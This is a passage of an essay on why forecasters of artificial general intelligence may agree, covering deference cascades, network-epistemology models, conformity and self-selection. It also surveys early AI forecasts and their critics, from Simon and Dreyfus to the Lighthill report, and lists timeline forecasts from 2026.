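The cascade also depends on people giving yes-or-no answers. If Chen had stated a probability, she would have said 67%, but she would have said 89% if her calculation had agreed with Ada's and Bruno's, so Dana could have worked out Chen's result. Dana would need to realise, though, that Chen's 67% already includes what Ada and Bruno said. If she treated it as a third piece of evidence for yes, she would reach 89% before considering her own calculation, instead of the correct 67%. This mistake, called double counting, is probably a bigger danger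 for timelines than a strict cascade, since forecasters usually give dates or probabilities.

### Ten sources or a thousand?

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that double counting was common in the AI safety community. Many people stated timelines, but few seemed to have worked them out themselves, and hardly anyone said where their view came from. Clarke thought members might be treating one another's dates as independent when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too confident, and they might think the question nearly settled because they kept hearing the same answer.

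The figure of ten was a guess, but one reader described a case that fits. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain level of capability. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked a couple of these trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Copying can spread a good forecast, but a dozen people repeating this one did not make it more likely to be true.

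Another commenter pointed out that people can defer without noticing. Someone who hears "AI is ten years away, because of these technical reasons" may think the reasons persuaded them when they mostly trusted the speaker. The speaker may also not know the counterarguments, or may not mention them. The same commenter quoted the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, who found that cascades formed consistently in the laboratory, and that misleading early signals sometimes started a run of wrong decisions that continued despite better signals later.

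Clarke then surveyed forum users about whom they deferred to, and published the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). The 91 respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting AI from trends in computing power. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

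The results only partly support the original suspicion. Clarke was surprised by how many different people the respondents named and by how many respondents claimed a view of their own. But the respondents were volunteers, and some of the less prominent people they named may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky. One commenter added that people like to think they have an independent view, so even an anonymous survey may show only whom they claim to defer to. The answers also date from October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and the most influential forecasters may be different now.

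A standard formula shows how much overlap matters. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.25, this comes to 3.9, and adding thousands more would never raise it above 4. The formula doesn't care why the errors are correlated. A hundred people who each read Cotra's report closely and never discussed it would still share any mistake in it, so agreement based on shared evidence can also be weaker than it looks.

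Some forecasters try to avoid the problem by keeping two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. A commenter on Toby Ord's essay *broad timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. These were close to the commenter's view without deference, which they preferred to state "to avoid deference cascades". Accounting for others' opinions made their median a little later. The commenter admitted the two estimates were hard to separate, because their own reasoning had come partly from talking to many people.

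### When talking less helps

Zollman (2025) describes network epistemology as the study of how the structure of social networks affects the beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon. One of its best-known results, from his *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), is that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it then takes longer to reach the right conclusion.

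Zollman's simulation works much like Holman and Bruner's model of drug-company funding, except that there is no company. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) illustrates it with doctors who can prescribe an old drug that works 50% of the time or a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new drug is better or worse. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients per round. Prescribing the old drug produces no evidence about the new one, so if every doctor gives up on the new drug, the mistake becomes permanent.

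When all the doctors see all the results, one unlucky batch can persuade everyone to stop using the new drug. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the same batch persuades only a few to stop. The others carry on testing, and the mistaken doctors can later learn from their results. Nobody in the model fears disapproval or wants to agree, yet the well-connected group settles too early, much as a group with groupthink would.

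Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values and found that the benefit of sparse communication usually disappeared. With ten doctors, the benefit was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and zero once it worked 52.5%. It also shrank when groups were larger or doctors collected more data per round. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the fully connected group took an average of 20 rounds and the ring took 1,977.

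They never saw the effect reverse in this model, so they object that it matters only when a problem is hard, the group is small and data are scarce. They also think sharing less data is an odd response to having too little. A community could instead support some stubborn or exploratory members who keep testing the unpopular option, or demand more evidence before settling. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated the problem on a network built from records of real people's contacts. Wrong consensus occurred only in the fully connected network used for comparison, and only on the harder problems.

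Forecasting AGI seems to meet all of Rosenstock and colleagues' conditions, but their model fits timelines badly in another respect. In the model, a group that gives up on the better drug stops getting evidence about it, whereas a group that wrongly concludes that AGI is far away will still see new AI systems, because other people build them. The model applies more naturally to forecasting methods, since a specialty that drops a method early will not learn how well it would have done.

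In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) cite Zollman's work to argue that diverse teams of AI systems would make discoveries a single system would miss. One of their examples is the bacterial explanation of ulcers. In 1954 a single influential study seemed to rule bacteria out, and research on the idea nearly disappeared for decades. They compare this kind of early convergence to groupthink, although a misleading study that everyone had read could have produced it without any pressure to agree.

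### A taste for conformity

People may also simply prefer to do what their colleagues do. Weatherall and O'Connor added this preference to a similar model, in which one option works 50% of the time and a better one 55%. A member values option A at

$$u_A = k(a-b) + \hat p_A$$

where $\hat p_A$ is the member's estimate of how often A works, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of neighbours who chose A and B in the last round, and $k$ is the strength of the preference for conformity.

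In randomly connected groups of ten, the whole group ended up choosing the better option in 96% of runs when $k$ was almost zero, but in only 55% when $k=0.1$. At $k=1$, every member made the same choice in 99% of runs, but every member also believed it was the better one in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor compare the members who privately disagreed with what they were doing to Charles Maitland, a physician who had seen in Turkey that deliberate infection with a mild dose of smallpox protected people, but hesitated to perform the procedure in front of other doctors in England.

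These results assume a fairly strong preference for conformity. At $k=0.1$, a member whose four neighbours all choose A would lose 0.8 units of value by choosing B, sixteen times the true difference between the options. Conformity did less harm when the better option worked much more often than the other.

Conformity can even help when people share opinions but not data. In a separate model from 2010, Zollman had each member form an opinion from private evidence and then repeatedly adopt the majority view among their neighbours. This often made the group more accurate, because the first opinions were independent and following the majority combined them. The fusion workshop went wrong because people heard one another before answering. If all 100 had written down their results first, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

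### Independent teams and replication

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) provides some of the best real-world evidence that independence matters. It uses a large set of automated experiments to check 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene.

Two papers on the same claim agreed about the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time when they had an author in common, and 88.9% of the time when they were by separate teams. Agreement between papers that shared an author was thus more common but less informative. Among 2,493 claims with support from several papers, the odds of replication were about 6.3 times as high for claims with the most independent sets of authors as for those with the least independent. If a claim with the least independent authors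 had a 50% chance of replicating, one with the most independent authors would have about an 86% chance. Using a wider range of methods had about the same effect.

Danchev and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to replicate when more papers agreed on them. Claims with very strong support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5% more often than chance would predict, compared with 19% for claims with the weakest support, most of which came from a single paper.

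The study is observational, so independence may not have caused all of the difference. A large, obvious effect may attract more independent teams and also be easier to replicate. Overlapping teams may agree because they use the same cells and equipment, without anybody ignoring contrary results. The outcome measure was also crude, since chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, and the claims as a whole did only slightly better. But Danchev and colleagues could at least compare the papers with an outside standard. AGI forecasters have no such standard yet, so they cannot check whether agreement among close colleagues is less reliable than agreement among strangers.

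### People who already believed

The commenter who warned about hidden deference also described a "paradox of expert opinion". Outsiders who want to know whether string theory is true would naturally ask string theorists, but few physicists would have entered the field if they had thought it was false. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of those who specialised in religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents. We can't tell from these percentages whether studying the arguments makes philosophers religious or religious philosophers are more likely to study the arguments.

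The same problem arises when people join a field because of its timeline. Suppose that 1,000 graduates consider working on AI safety, and 200 of them expect AGI within 20 years. If 30% of those 200 and 2% of the other 800 join, the field gains 60 people who expect AGI within 20 years and 16 who don't. About 79% of its new members hold a view that only 20% of the graduates hold. As with selection by funders, this can happen without anyone changing their mind.

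Experts in every subject select themselves, which isn't enough reason to ignore them. People who think medicine is useless don't become doctors, but nobody dismisses doctors' agreement about vaccines on that account. Self-selection is a stronger reason to discount agreement about timelines. Doctors can regularly check their beliefs against what happens to patients, whereas it may take decades to find out whether a timeline was right. Also, the prospect of AGI arriving soon is a common reason to work on AI safety, but people rarely become cardiologists because of their view on a disputed question in cardiology.

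Skeptics outside the field are self-selected too. A machine learning researcher who becomes convinced that AGI will arrive within five years may well move into safety work or join a leading AI company, which leaves the remaining researchers more skeptical on average. A poll of university researchers would miss those who left, and so understate how many people trained in the subject expect AGI soon.

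Changes of mind after people join are more informative. If half of the 16 doubters came to expect AGI within 20 years, and only six of the 60 believers moved the other way, something inside the field would be changing minds in one direction. The cause might be good arguments, but it could also be copying or pressure.

### Miller's conditions

In 2013 the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed that outsiders should treat a consensus as knowledge-based when the members' having found the truth is the best explanation of why they agree. He thought this was likely under three conditions:

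1. The members share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they really do agree on the same thing.
2. Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
3. The people who agree are socially diverse, which makes a shared bias or interest a less likely explanation.

Agreement on AI timelines has trouble meeting the first condition because people define AGI differently and a label such as "short timelines" can cover a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but according to Ord's essay, he gives only a 28% chance that transformative AI (AI capable of dramatic change across civilisation) will arrive before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. He gives a 24% chance that it will arrive after January 2037. Two people who both say they have short timelines may therefore disagree by several years about when it will arrive.

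Forecasters can cite several kinds of evidence, such as trends in computing power, test results and surveys of researchers. These count as separate evidence only to the extent that they could have pointed to different dates. A survey adds little to a trend if its respondents based their answers on it. Likewise, a date that AI safety researchers share with academics who dislike their movement would deserve more weight than one they share only with people funded by the same donors.

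Miller's conditions make it more likely that a group agrees because of what it knows, but they don't guarantee it. A group can also be right without meeting them. For example, the physicists who assessed the safety of their own collider were hardly diverse, but they made a good case.

### Telling the explanations apart

Even long after the event, it can be hard to tell why people agreed. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply, but most of his colleagues rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest these colleagues may have been conforming. They may instead have been so sure of existing theories of disease that his results didn't convince them, or they may have distrusted his data because they thought him a crank.

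For a specialty that is still arguing about its timeline, researchers could collect evidence in advance. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| | Shared evidence | Copying | Self-selection | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public estimates | Match | Match | Match | Differ |
| Newcomers' estimates on arrival | Vary, then converge | Vary, then converge | Already agree | Vary, then converge in public |
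| People who leave | Mostly keep their estimate | Drift towards their new colleagues | Often left because they had come to doubt it | Reveal doubts they already had |
| New evidence | Moves estimates promptly | Moves them once prominent forecasters react | Changes who joins and leaves | Moves private estimates first |

A gap between people's private and public estimates of when AGI will arrive would be the clearest sign of pressure or a wish to conform. If there is no gap, pressure is less likely but still possible, because people can come to believe what they first said to fit in. Anyone comparing the estimates would have to use the same definition of AGI and ask for the same probabilities in both settings, or a gap might only reflect different wording.

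People who leave a research community have less reason to please their former colleagues, so if several of them separately described the same hidden doubts, that would be good evidence of pressure. But some will hold a grudge or want to please a new employer. People who left for reasons unrelated to timelines are a useful comparison. If they keep the same estimate after years among people who disagree with it, they probably weren't just copying their former colleagues.

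Copying is easiest to detect by timing. Suppose a laboratory publishes a surprising result on Monday and a well-known forecaster comments on it on Friday. If members change their estimates by Wednesday, they are probably responding to the result. If their estimates stay the same until the weekend and then all move by about as much as the forecaster's, they are probably copying. A researcher would need estimates from before Monday to measure these changes, and would have to repeat the comparison over several results, since members may have waited until the weekend to read the paper.

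A careful forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2040, should sometimes rise and sometimes fall. If a specialty's average estimate rises after every encouraging result but never falls after a disappointing one, its members are not treating the evidence evenly, even if their private and public estimates match.

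## Doubts about timelines in early AI research, 1956 to 1974

Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The field's founders soon began predicting when machines would match people. Most of the predicted dates passed decades ago, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what happened.

A few laboratories did most of the research. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy founded one at MIT in 1959, and McCarthy left a few years later to start another at Stanford. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell led a third at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. All four men had been at Dartmouth. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, military rather than commercial money drove the research. Much of that money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency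 (ARPA), which in 1963 gave MIT $2.2 million to start Project MAC, the computing project that housed Minsky's group.

These researchers dominated their specialty but not computing as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bolter (1984) recalls that in the 1960s Minsky and his colleagues were "misfits" among people who used computers for engineering and business.

Insiders also wrote most of the field's histories, a problem raised in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. Many of the best-known anecdotes come from Pamela McCorduck's 1979 book *Machines Who Think*, and she was close to her subjects. She dedicated her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), partly to Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher and one of her dearest friends. In *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, Mirowski (2003) found that she had passed over remarks that didn't fit her story. For example,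 Newell and Simon's collaborator J. C. Shaw told her that he saw AI mainly as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics.

### What Simon and Minsky promised

The 1957 predictions below are as quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). The others come from Muehlhauser's (2016) Open Philanthropy study of old AI forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
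|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 |
| Simon, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | 1967 |
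| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | No date (Minsky was 33, and died in 2016) |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About the 1990s |

A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than forecast. But some of the forecasts are less bold than they sound. Simon's 1960 sentence was about what machines could do technically, and in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. Minsky hedged his 1961 sentence with "may".

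Writers often cite a more extreme forecast from 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The quotation should not count as evidence of what Minsky thought.

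Other people in and around the field were openly unsure about dates. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider discussed an Air Force study that estimated machines would do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that this would leave about 15 years in which people and computers worked as partners, but that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Two years later he took charge of the ARPA office that funded AI. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected the machine needed for this around 1994, give or take ten years, and said so in print.

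In a survey published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50 years. Most of them therefore did not expect human-level AI within 20 years by the early 1970s, though they may have been more hopeful in 1965. The survey did not cover what they thought their colleagues believed.

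### Dreyfus checks the forecasts

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s. According to Frank Rose's magazine profile *The Black Knight of A.I.* (1985), some of his students were also taking classes with Minsky and told him that AI researchers were about to solve the problems of perception and understanding he was teaching. Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close military ties, and Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired Dreyfus through this connection to assess Newell and Simon's AI work. RAND issued his assessment, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965.

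Simon's 1957 predictions had two years left, so Dreyfus looked at shorter forecasts whose deadlines had passed. In 1960 the builder of a geometry program had written that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so. In 1957 another researcher had promised a machine that could read a whole printed page in about two years. By 1959 the best estimates were five years, and in 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard saw no versatile print reader coming. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and high-quality automatic translation still looked remote.

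Chess mattered most because many researchers thought that whatever made someone great at chess was the core of human intelligence. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a chess program they had not finished debugging. Other writers soon claimed that machines played a good game. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus accused its creators of keeping quiet about its poor results while the myth of its success spread.

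In each area, Hubert Dreyfus found that researchers had quick success on easy problems and then met unexpected difficulty. Looking for this pattern was a good way to test a specialty's optimism, and much of his evidence came from AI researchers themselves. Newell had admitted in 1962 that most of the organisational problems in his programs were still unsolved to some extent. Oettinger called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation "grim". Researchers could publish frank accounts of current failures, whatever the field's leaders were saying about the distant future.

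In the rest of his paper, Dreyfus argued that digital computers could never do much of what people do. He said a good chess player finds an undefended rook by sensing from the whole board that something is going on in one area, rather than by checking every piece, and only then starts to "count out" possible moves. Dreyfus thought people rely on three abilities that programs lack: using information at the edge of awareness, telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental, and tolerating ambiguity until a decision requires precision. He concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that important progress in chess or ordinary language would need a completely different sort of machine.

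### Papert's reply and the chess match

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in Minsky's group, answered Dreyfus in a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), marked as a draft and not for distribution. His main complaint was that whenever a particular method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. Papert also objected that Dreyfus treated difficulties Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs as obstacles for every possible program, and that he never asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity would do better.

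Papert puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30 in chess and about 7 in checkers, which computers already played well. Looking six moves ahead means considering $30^6$, or 729 million, sequences in chess, but only $7^6$, or about 118,000, in checkers, so chess needs roughly 6,200 times as much work. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would make up that difference in about 25 years. This estimate is crude, because real programs skip unpromising moves, but it suggests that Simon's ten-year forecast was much too short and that Dreyfus was wrong to treat a long delay as a permanent limit.

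In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program beat him easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about that phrase, but he had also said that significant progress in chess would have to wait for a new kind of computer, and Papert could fairly ask whether Greenblatt's program counted as such progress.

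The match did not support Simon's forecast, since beating a philosopher is much easier than beating the world champion. Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967. Two months later, Papert wrote that the field's leaders, Simon in particular, could more easily be accused of publicly underestimating AI's achievements and potential.

### Manner or message?

Papert's memo and the newsletter date from the time, but most of the evidence that colleagues mistreated Dreyfus is later recollection. The best-known story comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Weizenbaum recalled that he was the only member of the AI community who would be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus, and that he did so deliberately because he disapproved of how the others behaved. Weizenbaum disagreed with Dreyfus's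 position, so he had little reason to flatter him. But he told the story many years later, after he had fallen out with the field. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a collection of quotations, includes an MIT colleague's remark to McCorduck that Weizenbaum hadn't "done a damn thing since ELIZA".

Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus at RAND, said he had expected an impartial critic and was surprised by such a scathing paper. He delayed it, then decided that disliking its conclusion did not justify withholding it. The paper became one of RAND's best sellers. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* notes that people who cite Dreyfus today often believe his career suffered. He may have suffered socially, but Papert's memo describes him as an associate professor at MIT in 1968, and he went on to a long career at Berkeley.

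AI researchers answered Dreyfus's criticism at book length rather than ignoring it. They were angry partly because of his manner. He compared them to alchemists and said their optimism bordered on self-delusion. Douban's *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus* reports the historian Daniel Crevier's view that some of Dreyfus's comments proved perceptive, and that researchers might have acted on them sooner if he had been less aggressive.

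Oettinger was as pessimistic about translation as Dreyfus and had even praised his analysis, yet in 1964 he joined the official committee that would decide the subject's future. Unlike Dreyfus, he had built translation programs, and he confined his doubts to a problem he knew. AI researchers could evidently tolerate pessimism about the pace of progress. Dreyfus combined his pessimism with insults, a philosophical argument that the whole enterprise was misconceived, and technical claims that Papert could pick apart. Papert in turn cast him as an outsider, calling him an "amateur observer" whose conclusions any taxi driver shared. Dreyfus's manner and his claim about limits probably both made it easy to disregard what he had got right about pace.

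### Which symptoms of groupthink appear

Overconfidence and stereotyping of outsiders are the easiest of Janis's symptoms of groupthink to find in this record. If Weizenbaum remembered correctly, people who associated with a critic also faced social pressure. Armer briefly acted a little like a mindguard, but then released the paper.

This case does not meet Janis's strict standard for groupthink. The evidence for self-censorship is thin. Newell and Oettinger published their difficulties, and although Dreyfus charged that Simon hid his, Papert hotly disputed this. Researchers were not unanimous either, since Licklider gave an estimate of 10 to 500 years and answers to the survey varied.

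Overconfidence from early success is a simpler explanation than groupthink for most of the bad forecasts. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, described how quick progress on some problems had convinced many of his colleagues that a working system was close. They had not realised that these were the easy problems. Researchers could make this mistake without any pressure to agree. A few famous leaders also announced dates, which probably made it worse, as the groupthink experiments on leadership would suggest.

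### Right about dates, wrong about limits

Dreyfus was more accurate than Simon about timelines. By 1985, according to Rose, AI researchers could not say when computers would handle any problem a person could, and many thought it was hundreds of years away. *AI prediction case study 1* warns that hindsight makes early forecasters look more foolish than they were. Muehlhauser tried to imagine reading the debate at the time and guessed, without confidence, that Dreyfus would have persuaded him.

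Dreyfus was badly wrong about the limits of digital computers. The chess computer that won in 1997 relied heavily on counting out moves very quickly, a method he had thought insufficient. Later digital computers also learned to translate and to recognise faces. McCorduck quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who thought that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, played "intuitively and beautifully". Dreyfus's defenders can reply that such programs learn from experience rather than follow rules written by people, which is closer to his account of human skill. That is a fair point about rules, but these programs still run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said were the wrong kind of machine.

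He also made his own forecast in 1985, when he offered to bet that the matter would be settled within 20 years. He suspected that people would have given up trying by then. In 2005 they were still trying, though many had moved from hand-written rules to statistical learning.

### The ALPAC and Lighthill reports

Unlike Dreyfus, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), on which Oettinger sat, had influence over research funding. American government agencies that paid for machine translation set up the committee in 1964, and it reported in 1966. It found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. Human translators were cheaper, and there was no shortage of them. The committee recommended supporting basic research in linguistics and tools to help translators.

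Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook as saying that the government then cancelled all funding for academic translation projects. "All" may be too strong, because the US Air Force was using the translation system SYSTRAN by 1970, but American research did shrink drastically for years. The committee was right about the near future. It is much harder to say whether the cuts delayed the systems that eventually worked, because those depended on computers and collections of text that nobody had in 1966.

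In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI. He concluded in his 1973 report that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possibilities that also makes chess hard. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but not in the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect them. According to one history Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report to justify ending support for AI at all but two universities.

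This was a heavy penalty, but it doesn't look much like suppression. The council printed replies from AI researchers alongside the report, and the BBC broadcast a debate between Lighthill and three of his critics. AI researchers could still complain that an outsider had judged a whole field in a few months. It remains unknown whether the council held AI to a stricter standard than other young sciences, which is the question in Martin's double standard test. A feud among researchers at Edinburgh, Britain's main AI centre, had also helped prompt the review.

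American funding tightened for a different reason. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military use. It applied to every science and had nothing to do with forecasts for AI. Its effect on AI was uneven. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in a history Muehlhauser cites, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up. Accounts in which doubters cut off AI's money in 1973 combine separate decisions in two countries.

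### The perceptron controversy

Some of the doubters were AI researchers. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple neural networks that learned from examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools: one took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning and used statistics. Minsky, Simon and their colleagues belonged to the first school, and Rosenblatt belonged to the second. His work also attracted extravagant promises. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected his machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious.

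In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not do certain tasks. The best-known example is reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ (1 for on, 0 for off) answers yes when

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>t$$

When both inputs are off, the answer must be no, so $t$ cannot be negative. When only one is on, the answer must be yes, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each exceed $t$. Their sum then also exceeds $t$, so any weights that meet these conditions make the perceptron wrongly output yes when both inputs are on.

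A network with an extra layer can solve the problem easily, by using one unit to detect whether at least one input is on and another to detect whether both are. Nobody then had a good general way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert proved the limits of the simple perceptron, but they had only a hunch that extending it to more layers would prove sterile. Many readers took the book as a refutation of neural networks in general. A year earlier, Papert had accused Dreyfus of the same mistake, treating the failure of one method as the failure of all.

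Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the proofs alone did not settle the matter, since researchers close to the subject could read the results in different ways. In his account, the view that neural networks had to be abandoned became official as the logic-based school built up its own institutions, authority and system for allocating money. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes a Navy research official on how much more ARPA spent on that school than the Navy spent on Rosenblatt.

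Supporters of neural networks stopped working on them for different reasons, which Olazaran (1993) traces group by group in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*. Before *Perceptrons* appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had begun turning to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had begun moving towards logic-based AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. This looks more like selection than groupthink, since people left for work that was going better or was easier to fund, and few remained to train students. There was also some hostility, which Papert (1988) later acknowledged, explaining that he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted.

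They had a case, because networks large enough to be impressive would have been far too slow on the computers of 1969, and the method that made it practical to train several layers did not become widely known until 1986. But once most people had left, hardly anyone was looking for such a method. Similarly, in Zollman's model, nobody learns more about a drug once every doctor has stopped prescribing it. Olazaran found that when neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers also rewrote the official history of the controversy.

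## Doubts about timelines in AI safety and the AI industry since 2015

By 2015 neural networks had become good enough at recognising images and playing games that some researchers again expected machines to match people within a few decades. Companies such as OpenAI made AGI their stated aim, and effective altruists began funding research on its dangers. Critics have since accused both groups of convincing themselves that AGI would arrive soon. Others complain that academics and funders sidelined anyone who expected it soon.

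The charge against people with early dates amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. People in AI safety and at the leading AI companies agree on earlier dates for AGI than equally well-informed outsiders do.
2. Insiders who doubt those dates lose standing, invitations or money.
3. This cost explains the agreement better than evidence or self-selection does.
4. Everyone else should therefore give the agreement less weight.

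### Forecasts in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This falls short of AGI, since the company might still need people for all its other work. In its next update, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

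The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May 2026 survey, which asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050.

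The "if" matters. Someone who gives a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, and otherwise has a median of 2050, thinks there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which puts their overall median at around 2057. (This is rough, because it treats several medians from a panel as one person's forecast.)

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. But the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. The 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled timeline.

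In July 2026, volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the site's definition as too strict, because it includes robotics and so could exclude a system that does most remote work, and too loose, because it doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight. The forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

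| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
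| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. So some prominent insiders do expect AGI much earlier than most outside experts do.

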